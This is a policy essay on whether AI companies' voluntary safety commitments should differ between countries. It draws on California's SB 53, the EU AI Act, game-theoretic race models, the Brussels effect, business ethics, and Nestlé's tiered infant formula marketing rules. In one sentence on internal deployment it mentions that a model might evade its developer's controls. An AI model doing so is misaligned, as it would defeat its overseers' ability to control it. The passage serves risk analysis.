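# Should voluntary AI safety commitments differ from country to country?

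## What it means for a safety commitment to vary by country

AI companies make public promises about safety that go beyond what the law requires, and they offer the same models in countries whose laws differ. Suppose a developer announces that outside experts will test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. One country where it does business requires such tests by law. Another does not, rivals there release without testing, and waiting for the testers delays the developer's release by six weeks. The developer has to decide whether its promise holds in the second country.

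*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that legal duties on outside evaluation already differ. Illinois's recently approved S.B. 315 requires it. California and New York only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to outside evaluation unless a model resembles an existing safe one or they cannot find qualified experts.

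Even a plain "no" from the hypothetical developer could mean several things. Testers examine a model once, not once per country, so if Illinois requires the test, the results exist for everybody. The developer can still release the model in the second country before the testers finish, or release it there without the safeguards they recommended. In the sense that matters here, a commitment varies by country when people in one country get less of what was promised than people in another, or get it later.

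The question matters in 2026 because companies building much the same technology face several arrangements at once. The EU has a binding AI Act and its code of practice, the United States has a set of state laws and a voluntary White House accord, and China has an industry alliance's "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among its references. Any policy for the whole industry has to fit all of these. Some people fear that differing promises would start a race to the bottom, in which companies or governments lower their standards to avoid losing out to others with lower ones. Others point to the Brussels effect, in which a strict jurisdiction's rules spread to other countries because companies find one standard cheaper than several.

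### The basic terms

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its conduct without being legally required to. Breaking it carries no penalty, and often nobody monitors whether the company keeps it, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on promises made to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed about themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A low score may mean that a company disclosed little, not that it broke a promise, since most of the promises didn't require companies to publish anything. But if outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps a promise at all, they can hardly tell whether it keeps it equally well in different countries.

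The companies that made these White House promises intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. That is clear enough for one country, but it leaves open whether a new law in one country ends a company's promise in the others where it operates.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. Legislators usually define "most capable" with a number. California's frontier-model law, SB 53 (2025), applies the term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's most demanding tier starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Among the models for which the research group Epoch AI had estimates in May 2026, CSIS counted three above California's threshold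 and around fifteen between the two. A company can therefore be a frontier developer under the EU's threshold but not under California's, even before it makes any voluntary commitments.

The third term is the safety framework, a developer's published document saying how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to publish one that set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

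California's legislators then found that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, and made them a legal requirement. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. A commitment that a developer makes voluntarily can therefore become legally binding. The law does not require the hypothetical developer to hire outside testers, but if its Californian framework says it will hire them, it must do so. We therefore need a separate term, "compliance framework", for a document that a developer publishes to meet a particular law, as distinct from its own voluntary policy.

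### Which country counts

"By country" is ambiguous because a company can have its headquarters in one country, train a model in another, sell it in a third, and serve a user in a fourth.

The Seoul commitments define a signatory's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. When signatories set their risk thresholds, they should take input from that government, as appropriate, and the thresholds should align with international agreements it has joined. Two companies with headquarters in different countries could therefore sign the same text and end up with different thresholds, even if they sell to the same customers in the same city.

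The place of training matters because some dangers arise before a developer releases a model. Thieves can steal the model's weights, and the model can evade its developer's controls inside the company. California's SB 53 covers this stage by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.

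Once a provider places a general-purpose model on the Union market, the Act covers the provider wherever it is established. Under *Recital 106*, an explanatory passage that the European Commission publishes with the Act, the provider also needs a policy for complying with Union copyright law, wherever it trained the model, so that no provider gains an advantage in the Union by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

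New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), compared the two states' laws and observed that California's SB 53 has no specific language about activity within California. The firm thought it unclear whether any developer would fall under only one of the laws.

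The user is usually in the country where the AI system is sold, but a company in Ohio can buy access to a system and send its output to an office in Lyon. The EU AI Act also covers that case, because it applies to providers and business users outside the Union when people inside it use the system's output. For consumer products, the user's location is often the easiest of the four to act on, because a company can switch a feature off in one country and leave it on in another.

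xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, did this in January 2026 after users had produced sexualised images of real women and children. The social media platform X, where Grok runs, announced two different blocks, which DW, the German broadcaster, quoted. One stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, and applied to all users. The other stopped users from generating such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

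Whether the testing promise can differ among users of the same model depends on which place the developer ties it to. If the developer ties it to its headquarters or to the place of training, the promise applies either everywhere the model is used or nowhere. If the developer ties it to the market or the user's location, the promise can apply in Chicago but not in Jakarta.

### Law and the threat of law

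Two countries with identical statutes can put very different amounts of pressure on a company. One government may be content with the law as it stands, while in the other country a minister is threatening a ban, a bill is in committee, or a regulator has opened an investigation. "Regulatory pressure" here means the threat of law, so varying a promise with regulatory pressure is different from varying it with the law itself.

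Government pressure does seem to lead companies to make voluntary commitments. Heritier and Eckert (2007), in *New modes of governance in the shadow of hierarchy*, studied industry self-regulation in European environmental policy and concluded that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. They also found that public control over the companies' conduct was weak once the companies had headed off the legislation. Suijs and colleagues (2019) found a related problem in a formal model where firms decide how much to disclose while a regulator threatens stricter rules. In many cases the firms can deter the regulator only if some disclose more than others, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to its rivals. An old study of environmental agreements and a theoretical model are thin evidence about AI companies, but the mechanism does not depend on what a company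 makes.

Something similar may have happened in Washington in 2026. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, the White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. In the same period, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS reports the two developments as parallel and does not claim that the first caused the second.

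*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that before xAI announced the block, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot, Britain and the EU were investigating, and California had just opened an inquiry. This pressure probably explains why xAI acted that week, but law alone decided where the block on generating images applied. The Associated Press, Kurtenbach's agency, tested Grok the next morning and found that free users could still open the image-editing tool, although xAI had said that it was now for paying subscribers only.

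An outsider can check a promise that varies with a country's laws by reading the statutes. There is no equivalent text for a promise that varies with political pressure, because it depends on who is in office and how seriously the company takes them. Laws and pressure can also have opposite effects, because a threatened law gives a company a reason to promise more, while an enacted one may give it a reason to retire the promise, as the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments expected to do.

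### Five designs

After a company decides which country counts, it must still decide how much the content of its promise can differ between countries. The table applies five designs to the hypothetical developer.

| Design | Where the law requires outside testing | Where no law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform commitment | The developer's own test before release | The same test before release |
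| Common floor with local additions | The developer's own test, plus anything more that the law demands | The developer's own test |
| Deference to local law | The test the law requires, provided the law is adequate | The developer's own test |
| Legal minimum only | The test the law requires | No test |
| Tiers set by local risk | A longer test if the country is in the higher-risk group | A longer test if the country is in the higher-risk group |

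Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes the leading developers' safety policies as uniform, in that each company sets the scope of its own policy and applies it identically across jurisdictions. This is one analyst's reading. A uniform commitment can still be weak, since a company may promise very little everywhere.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) gives a fairly clear example of the common floor. The company's "red-line principles", which include a refusal to let its models enable mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, apply to every deployment. Language and tone may change from country to country. Content may also be removed where local law requires it, in which case ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave,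 also makes an exception for local law. In consumer products, localization may never override rules that rank above guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Local law can therefore lower the floor for the rules this exception covers.

SB 53, a California law, sets out in detail how deference can work, though between a state and the federal government. A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and the state treats it as compliant as long as it does. If it falls short of the federal standard, it has violated the California law. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.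 A voluntary commitment built the same way would need someone to judge which countries' laws are good enough, because otherwise the company would decide for itself which laws release it from its own standard.

X's block on generating images where they are illegal is a legal minimum. A company that does only this has not, strictly speaking, made a voluntary commitment, but it can announce the measure in the same tone as one, and readers may not notice the difference. X said its other block, on editing photos, applied in every country. A single statement can therefore include both a measure that varies by country and one that does not, so it makes more sense to classify each promise separately than to classify a company's whole policy.

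Under a tiered commitment, a developer makes different promises for different groups of countries. For instance, it might require proof of identity before unlocking advanced hacking tools for users in countries with no police unit able to pursue cybercrime. This design is the hardest to judge from a distance because it can give people with the least legal protection either the weakest promises or the strongest. A company may promise more where regulators press hard and less where nobody is watching. Or it may promise more where the law is weak, because its own rule is the only protection people there have, and rely on the statute where the law is strong.

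## The arguments for one standard and for local variation

The case for one standard starts with competition. A safeguard costs a developer money, and it may delay a release or turn some customers away. Every company in the market bears the same burden if the law requires the safeguard, but if it's voluntary, a developer that drops it can sell sooner or more cheaply, and some customers will switch. The careful developer then has a reason to drop it too. If both drop it, both face harms that the safeguard would have prevented, and neither gains an advantage.

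Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this as a collective action problem. Following Amanda Askell and colleagues, he uses the term for a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. Whether AI companies are in that situation depends on how much they would gain or lose from each choice.

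### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies sell AI systems in a country with lax laws, and both have promised to run a filter that stops their systems from helping fraudsters. Using invented numbers, say the filter costs each company 6, and a company that drops it takes 3 in sales from a rival that keeps it. Each time a company drops the filter, both companies also suffer 5 in expected harm, because a scandal at one brings investigations and lost trust for the other too.

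| | Rival keeps its filter | Rival drops its filter |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its filter | Company −6, rival −6 | Company −14, rival −2 |
| Company drops its filter | Company −2, rival −14 | Company −10, rival −10 |

Dropping the filter improves a company's own result by 4 whatever the rival does. The company moves from −6 to −2 if the rival keeps its filter, and from −14 to −10 if the rival drops it. The company saves the filter's cost of 6, wins 3 in sales (or stops losing 3), and bears 5 in harm. Its rival loses 8, but the company has no reason to count that. So both drop the filter and finish at −10, although both would have preferred to keep it and finish at −6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

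The table omits fraud victims. Some live in the lax country, and others live abroad, where fraudsters can reach them by phone or email, so the losses of this second group are a spillover.

A penalty above 4 would stop the race. A law can impose one, but a voluntary promise carries no penalty, so the company has to fear something else, such as losing customers or staff, or the rival's response. Suppose the two companies meet in the same market every year, and each makes a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise to keep its filter only as long as the other does. A company that breaks the arrangement gains 4 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year, because both then earn −10 instead of −6. Keeping the filter is the better choice as long as the company values each year at least half as much as the year before. A company that expects someone to win the whole market soon may not value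 the later years that much. OpenAI expresses concern in its charter, which Felstead quotes, about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

Each company must also be able to tell whether the other has dropped its filter. That is harder if promises differ by country, because the other company may have kept the filter in the thirty countries where someone checked and dropped it elsewhere.

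The two companies could agree to keep the filter. Felstead warns that American antitrust law may discourage them, because an agreement between rivals about what they will not release can look like a restriction of output. He also lists market allocation, in which rivals divide up territories, as a possible concern. An agreement about which countries get which safeguards might come closer to market allocation than a uniform agreement would. He thinks even unfounded fears of prosecution can deter companies. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what safety coordination is permissible.

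The race also disappears if the filter costs less than 2 or the company's own share of the harm is above 9, because dropping the filter would no longer benefit the company. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that people overstate the cost of safety rules. He writes that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But a six-week delay may matter more to an AI company that releases a new model every few months than a chimney filter does to a steelworks.

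A company bears less of the harm it causes in countries where courts rarely award damages and regulators have few staff, so it gains more than 4 by dropping the filter there. The incentive to drop the filter is therefore strongest in the countries where people have the least protection.

The race described so far stays within one country. Variation lowers standards everywhere only if the lower standard spreads. One way it can spread is that governments relax their own rules when they see their companies losing business to laxer places. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. For example, in May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country needed it to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

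Unlike the two companies in the table, these governments may not gain anything by defecting. Abiri argues that a lead gained through deregulation does not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He cites figures published in 2025 in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If he is right, governments are racing because they believe they will benefit, and better evidence could stop them. The two companies would need a penalty to deter them even if they understood their situation perfectly.

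Rost argues that AI developers face the same pressure, because when one weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. That incentive doesn't show that companies have followed, and the example shows that a lot depends on what a company saves by dropping a safeguard in only some countries.

### When a strict country sets the standard

Suppose both companies also sell in a second country, whose law requires the filter. To drop it only in the lax country, a company has to build, test and maintain a separate version. If that costs more than 4, the company does better by keeping the filter in both countries. At a cost of 5, for example, a company that drops it alone ends up at −7, compared with −6 if it keeps it. People in the lax country then get the filter even though their country hasn't passed a law requiring it.

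EU rules can spread abroad through the Brussels effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford set out the conditions for this in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), and she listed five in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). The jurisdiction needs a large and fairly homogeneous consumer market, the capacity to regulate, and the political will to make strict rules. Its rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it unattractive to vary their products or conduct from market to market.

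AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Bradford thinks that few global companies can afford to stay out of the EU, but Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave if the regulations proved too burdensome. A company that left would not need a separate version for the EU. Market size therefore matters, since a company will accept the strict rules only if its sales there are worth more than it would save by leaving.

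The EU's capacity to enforce its AI rules is less certain. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both national authorities that the AI Act requires, according to Rost. This matters less for frontier developers, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself. Political will has also wavered, since the EU has deferred some key obligations, with backstop deadlines in late 2027.

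AI products meet the Brussels effect's condition about mobility because European users will not move abroad to get a less restricted chatbot. Research and training are much easier to move, which weakens the effect on a developer's internal work, and the AI Act's exemption for work before release weakens it further.

The condition about dividing products is the most important, and Bradford gives several reasons why a company might not divide them. Sometimes the law makes it impossible, as with a global merger, which cannot be blocked in one country and go ahead in another. Sometimes the technology makes it hard, which she thinks is often true of data privacy. Separate versions can also sacrifice economies of scale. And a company may be able to divide its product but prefer not to, because it wants one global brand and does not want customers elsewhere to learn that it treats Europeans better.

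A developer trains an AI model once, and anything it builds into the model at that stage is present in every country where the model is used. It could later train a less restrained version for some countries. That would cost far less than the original training run, but the developer would have to test and secure two models. Security for the model's weights is even harder to vary by country, because thieves could copy them from a poorly guarded data centre in one country however well they are guarded in others.

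Filters, identity checks, warnings and release dates are easy to vary by country. X set up its country-specific block on generating images during a scandal, so a separate local version evidently cost little. Paperwork is also easy to vary, since a developer can write one compliance framework for the EU and another for California. On the example's scale, a separate version may cost far more than 4 for security of the weights and close to nothing for a filter. There could therefore be a Brussels effect in a company's training and a race to the bottom in its product settings.

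Some strict rules also stay local because they are not acceptable abroad. Bradford notes that companies have not adopted China's stricter rules on online speech elsewhere, and she attributes this to the values of the companies and their customers.

### The case for letting promises differ

Some people would object even to a Brussels effect that works perfectly, because people in the countries it reaches had no say in the standard. For example, the government of a country with very few doctors might want an AI system to give detailed medical advice, including advice that European regulators would restrict. Its citizens would be harmed by wrong answers and helped by right ones. A developer in San Francisco that withheld the advice under a global policy would be overruling them on a risk that is mostly theirs.

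Rost makes a version of this criticism. He tests AI governance partly on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively. He values it partly because it produces better decisions and partly because communities should govern themselves. He rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments as "strained" on this test, the second-worst of four grades, because their uniform policies take no account of local preferences.

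ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) makes a similar complaint about exported law. The think tank argues that countries adopt EU rules to keep access to the European market, without democratic participation by the people affected or regard for local contexts, and it calls the market-access conditions coercive. Bradford describes the same process as peaceful, because nobody has to force companies to comply. ITIF and Bradford disagree about whether a choice is free when refusing means losing a very large market. On either view, a company's worldwide promise has weaker democratic credentials than an EU law like the AI Act, which at least went through a parliament that Europeans elected.

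The argument from democratic authority has a limit, as Rost's grades for other arrangements show. He rates American medical-device regulation as "adequate" on subsidiarity even though federal law restricts what the states can do, because the devices circulate nationally. He gives his top grade to the international nuclear inspection system, in which international inspectors check nuclear material and national bodies regulate the safety of power plants. By the same reasoning, the medical advice is a matter for the country whose patients receive it, but no country should decide alone about a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because its neighbours never agreed to the risk.

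Variation can also help people learn which safeguards work. If one country requires identity checks for a hacking tool and another relies on monitoring, both can find out which stops more crime. American courts are a modest example. According to Rost, states decide for themselves whether judges may use software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools after criticism. No single faulty tool can compromise courts across the whole country. But nobody monitors the tools across states, and jurisdictions do not share performance data, so each state learns much less from the others than it could. To learn from variation, the AI industry would need a common definition of an incident and somewhere to report incidents. It would also have to limit its experiments to cases where people can recover from mistakes.

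### Weak laws and conflicting laws

If commitments may differ between countries, a company needs a way to tell a reasonable difference from an excuse. In *Values in Tension*, the philosopher Thomas Donaldson (1996) looked for a middle position for managers working abroad, between relativism, which follows local custom, and absolutism, which applies home standards everywhere. He thought that some activities are wrong in any country, but that this does not settle every difference between countries.

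*Inverting Donaldson's Framework* (Stark, 2015) explains that Donaldson also separated two kinds of disagreement. Norms differ in a conflict of relative development because the countries are at different stages of economic development, and in a conflict of culture because people hold different values. The medical chatbot is a conflict of relative development, and one can ask whether Europeans would want the same advice if they had as few doctors. A dispute about whether a chatbot should discuss alcohol or mock a religion is a conflict of culture, and economic growth may not end it.

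In a thought experiment, Stark reverses the scheme and asks what would follow if we treated the conflicts of relative development as arising because two economies interact at the same time. This fits AI quite well, because a fraudster in the poorer country can use the looser version on victims in the richer one, and the difference between the versions is then no longer a local matter.

In later work with Thomas Dunfee, Donaldson drew the boundary more formally. Freeman and Harris (2009) describe their theory as resting on "hypernorms", principles that resemble universal human rights. Communities may set their own norms within a "moral free space" as long as these do not materially conflict with the hypernorms. For an AI developer, the tone of a chatbot would fall inside that space, and helping a government find dissidents to jail would fall outside it. Much of AI safety is harder to place.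 For example, few people have settled views on whether hypernorms require six weeks of outside testing or leave that decision to each community.

Obeying local law does not settle the matter either. *Thomas Donaldson, Rights in the Global Market (1990)*, a set of lecture notes on his work, says the idea that a business need only obey the law is slightly plausible at home, where the laws are well developed, but much less plausible abroad. Many governments there lack the means to hold companies to a minimum standard, and an official may block a worker-protection law because he has a financial interest in the outcome. In such a country, a promise only to follow the law commits a company to very little.

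Under Principle 23 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, they should look for ways to honour the principles of those rights. According to the official commentary, this responsibility is the same in every country. If local conditions make it impossible to meet in full, a company should go as far as it can and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

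This permits less variation than it may seem to. The developer that promised outside testing before release faces no conflict in a country with no law on testing, because it can still keep its promise. A conflict would arise if, for example, a security law barred foreign testers from examining the model. Even then, the developer would have alternatives to simply dropping its promise. It could look for equally independent testers inside the country. BIICL, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, lists other responses to conflicting laws, including a legal challenge, delayed compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country.

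The Guiding Principles do leave room for different measures. The appropriate action depends on whether the company itself causes the harm and how much leverage it has over others who do. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irreversible. This supports giving more protection to the countries where a system is most dangerous. But the Principles concern human rights, so they set a minimum for conduct that could seriously hurt people and offer little guidance on other commitments, such as a promise to publish a safety framework.

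### Strict terms or more signatories

Commitments that allow for local differences may attract companies that would refuse uniform ones. For example, a developer might be willing to report incidents to its own government but legally unable to report them to a foreign one. That developer would not sign a commitment that required foreign reporting.

Suppose there are ten developers, and a strict text would reduce risk by 10 units at each one that signs it. If four sign, the total reduction is 40 units. A looser text would reduce risk by only 6 units per signatory, but if nine sign, the total is 54. With nine signatories, the looser text would beat the strict text's 40 as long as it reduced risk by more than about 4.4 units at each. But if six developers signed the strict text, its total would be 60, more than the looser text's 54.

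This arithmetic counts every developer equally. If the four strict signatories served 80 percent of all users, the next five 15 percent and the last one 5 percent, the strict text would give the average user 8 units of protection and the looser one 5.7. Using both texts might also achieve more than using either alone. If all nine signed the looser text and the four careful developers also kept the strict terms, the total, again counting developers equally, would be 70. But the four might switch to the easier terms once these were on offer, which would bring the total back to 54.

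The sum doesn't hold if the least careful developer sets the risk. Someone who wants help building a weapon can ask all ten developers and needs only one to agree. Neither text covers all ten, so on this assumption both are worth zero. A weak text worth 2 units would be better than either if all ten signed it. Country exceptions have the same effect as missing signatories. Even if all ten developers signed the strict text, its value would be zero if it allowed them to drop the safeguard in one country and outsiders could access the systems there.

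This weakest-developer argument doesn't apply to accidents, because each developer that adopts safeguards lowers the overall risk even if another stays outside. Suppose each developer without safeguards has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic accident in a given year, and that signing the strict text cuts this to 1 percent while signing the looser text cuts it to 4 percent. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 65 percent with no text, 49 percent with the strict text and its four signatories, and 38 percent with the looser text and its nine.

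For deliberate misuse, too, the least careful developer may not have a model good enough to be dangerous. In that case, other developers' safeguards protect people until it catches up. That could happen soon if capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri believes, but even a few months may be enough time to fix vulnerable software or warn hospitals.

### Promising more to head off a law

A company may promise more in one country than in another because it faces the threat of a law there. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls this threat the most obvious pressure behind industry self-regulation. Competition and local need don't fully explain why a company's promises would differ between countries.

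*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this can happen. It treats the public as a possible entrant into politics, much as a business might enter a market. Organising and campaigning take time and money, so companies can keep the public out by restraining themselves, which leaves it less to gain from a campaign.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies volunteer restraint worth 7, the law would add only 3, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. Companies need to offer just over 6 to prevent it. In a country where campaigning costs 9, perhaps because the press is weak or the parliament rarely passes anything, they need to offer just over 1. Where it costs more than 10, they need to offer nothing. Companies would therefore make very different promises in two countries with the same risks and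 laws.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was growing, and found that companies reduced their releases in response. Membership is only a rough measure of a political threat, but a reduction in releases is better evidence than a change in what companies said.

The same logic suggests that companies will retreat when the threat fades. If the cost of campaigning rises from 4 to 9, they can cut their restraint from just over 6 to just over 1 without provoking a law. They may keep measures that are expensive to reverse, such as equipment already in place, and some will worry that a sudden retreat would bring the campaigners back. But a company can abandon a promise to delay future releases just by issuing a new version of its policy. This retreat is an inference,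 because the toxic-release evidence concerns a growing threat, though Heritier and Eckert's findings from Europe also suggest it.

Governments may run voluntary schemes because they lack the political support for stronger measures. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) studies programmes in which governments offer modest help and good publicity to companies that reach environmental goals. In its model, governments may use these programmes as weak tools when political opposition makes environmental taxes impossible. Earlier, less general research had treated them as a cheap and superior way to pre-empt inefficient regulation. A government's voluntary AI accord could therefore mean either that companies fear a law or that everyone involved knows no law will pass.

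A rule that promises must be uniform can extend the effect of one country's threat to legislate, so that a promise made to satisfy Brussels also protects people in Jakarta. But it also makes the promise more expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 2 in each country, and promising it would avert a law that would cost the company 5 in one of them. The company would make the promise there. If the promise had to cover ten countries, the company would spend 20 to save 5, so it would make no promise. Uniformity helps most when extending a safeguard to more countries costs little, as when the developer has already built it into the model.

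### What to look for in other industries

Infant formula makers, international banks, chemical companies and internet firms have all worked under common standards in countries with different laws. If the race argument is right, companies in those industries would have weakened their standards where rivals did, and the weaker standards would have spread to countries that started out strict. A formula company with stricter rules for poorer countries would have struggled to keep them while competitors sold freely there. Banks allowed to defer to local law in some countries would have done so mainly to save money, and projects in those countries would have turned out worse.

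If the Brussels effect holds, by contrast, companies should have used a single standard except where varying it by country was cheap. For internet firms, privacy protections built into a product should therefore have spread to more countries than decisions about which posts to hide. A single worldwide standard would confirm the effect only if it were close to the strictest country's, since a race to the bottom would also produce a single standard.

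If local variation works as its defenders hope, commitments should differ between countries mainly where the risks or the quality of the law differ. Variation should also have brought in companies that would have refused a uniform text. National chemical associations, which carried out the same charter in their own ways, should have learned from one another, and the weaker ones should have improved.

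If companies were mainly trying to head off laws, none of that would predict their behaviour well. Their promises would have grown when legislation was close and shrunk or stalled once it no longer was, even if the risk to the public had stayed the same. AI developers would have promised most to the governments that could credibly regulate them.

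## Infant formula: stricter company rules in higher-risk countries

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, limits its marketing of infant formula more strictly in countries where many young children die or go hungry. This commitment is tiered by local risk and gives the most protection to the people in most danger.

### The boycott and the code

In the 1970s, campaigners accused Nestlé and other manufacturers of undermining breastfeeding in low-income countries, where many families had no clean water to mix with the powder. They organised boycotts and demanded an end to formula promotion. According to Nestlé, the dispute reached hearings in Washington in 1978. At an industry body's request, Senator Edward Kennedy then asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to sponsor a conference on marketing formula in developing countries. In 1979, Nestlé wrote internal guidelines that limited advertising and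 free samples, and activists founded the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN). In 1981, the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes.

Under the Code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples, or use discounts and special displays to sell it in shops. Their marketing staff should not seek contact with pregnant women or mothers. Companies should not promote formula through hospitals and clinics, offer health workers inducements to promote it, or pay bonuses based on formula sales. Labels should state that breastfeeding is superior and carry no pictures of babies. Companies may still sell formula and give health workers factual information about it.

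The assembly has since passed resolutions that extend the Code. A 2016 resolution extended it to milks marketed for children up to the age of three, according to the *BMS Marketing Index 2024* (2024) from the Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit that scores food companies. BMS stands for breast-milk substitutes.

The Code is a set of recommendations and carries no penalties. Under Article 11.1, governments should give effect to it in ways that suit their "social and legislative framework". Under Article 11.3, manufacturers should make sure their own conduct conforms to it, whatever governments do. A company is therefore bound only where a country has turned the Code into law or the company has made its own promise.

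Many countries have put only part of the Code into law. Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024) cites WHO's count that, as of March 2024, 33 countries had laws substantially aligned with the Code, 40 had moderately aligned laws, 73 had adopted some provisions, and 48 had no legal measures. Laws seem to matter. WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) reports that countries whose laws follow the Code more closely tend to have better breastfeeding rates, though governments that pass such laws may also spend more on midwives and maternity leave.

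### How the tiers work

Nestlé's executive board approved the company's infant formula policy in December 2021 (Nestlé, 2021). The policy classifies a country as higher-risk if more than 10 in every 1,000 children die before the age of five, or if more than 2 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished. All other countries are lower-risk.

| Product | Higher-risk countries | Lower-risk countries |
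|---|---|---|
| Infant formula, birth to 6 months | Nestlé's policy or national law, whichever is stricter | The same |
| Follow-on formula, 6 to 12 months | Nestlé's policy or national law, whichever is stricter | National law only |
| Other foods and drinks for babies under 6 months | Nestlé's policy or national law, whichever is stricter | National law only |
| Foods for babies over 6 months | National law only | National law only |
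| Growing-up milk, 1 to 3 years | National law only | National law only |

If a higher-risk country bans advertising for all milks up to the age of three, Nestlé must obey the ban, although its own policy stops at twelve months. In a higher-risk country with no law, the policy rules out advertising formula for a baby's first year, but Nestlé may advertise growing-up milk on television. In a lower-risk country with no law, it may also advertise follow-on formula.

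Most countries are classed as higher-risk. The accounting firm PwC put the number at 154 in a check of Nestlé's conduct in the Philippines. Nestlé (2025) reports applying its stricter practices in 163 countries, most of which have higher child mortality and malnutrition. The more lenient rules therefore apply only in a fairly small group of mostly rich countries.

The thresholds come from the entry criteria for FTSE4Good, a stock market index for investors who want responsible companies, rather than from Nestlé. The country figures come from UNICEF's public annual data. Nestlé rewrote its policy in 2010 to meet the index's criteria and in 2011 became the first formula maker to join it. If a company sorted countries by its own judgement, it could put an inconvenient market in the lenient tier, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. Fixed thresholds have a drawback, however. If a country's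 mortality rate falls from 11 to 9 and malnutrition is also low, the policy stops covering follow-on formula there, even if the country has no law to replace the policy.

The tiers have also changed over time. Nestlé's *Infant Food Marketing*, an older statement on the company's Canadian website, promises to apply the Code "in all developing countries". The 2021 policy extended the rules on formula for the first six months to every country, making them a common minimum. According to the trade publication IndiFoodBev, Nestlé stopped promoting this formula worldwide on 1 January 2023. Nestlé describes the change as a response to a 2020 call to action from civil society organisations. WHO and UNICEF joined the call, which asked every manufacturer to comply fully with the Code by 2030, according to Food Business Africa.

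FrieslandCampina, a Dutch dairy company that competes with Nestlé in China, Indonesia and Viet Nam, applies its policy to infant formula in all markets, according to ATNI. For milks for children aged six months to three years, it follows its own commitments in countries where the rules on these products are weaker. Its commitments for older children therefore depend on local law, while Nestlé's depend on child health. FrieslandCampina also makes commitments about growing-up milk, which Nestlé's policy leaves out in every country.

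### Whether the code was meant for everyone

Nestlé justifies its tiers by arguing that the Code matters most where sanitary, economic and social conditions are poor. The medical reasoning is sound. Breastfeeding protects babies against infection, and infection is more likely where the water is dirty, so the same advertisement can do more harm in a poor district than in a rich one. If a company will accept only a limited number of restrictions on its marketing, accepting them in the poorer country will probably save more lives.

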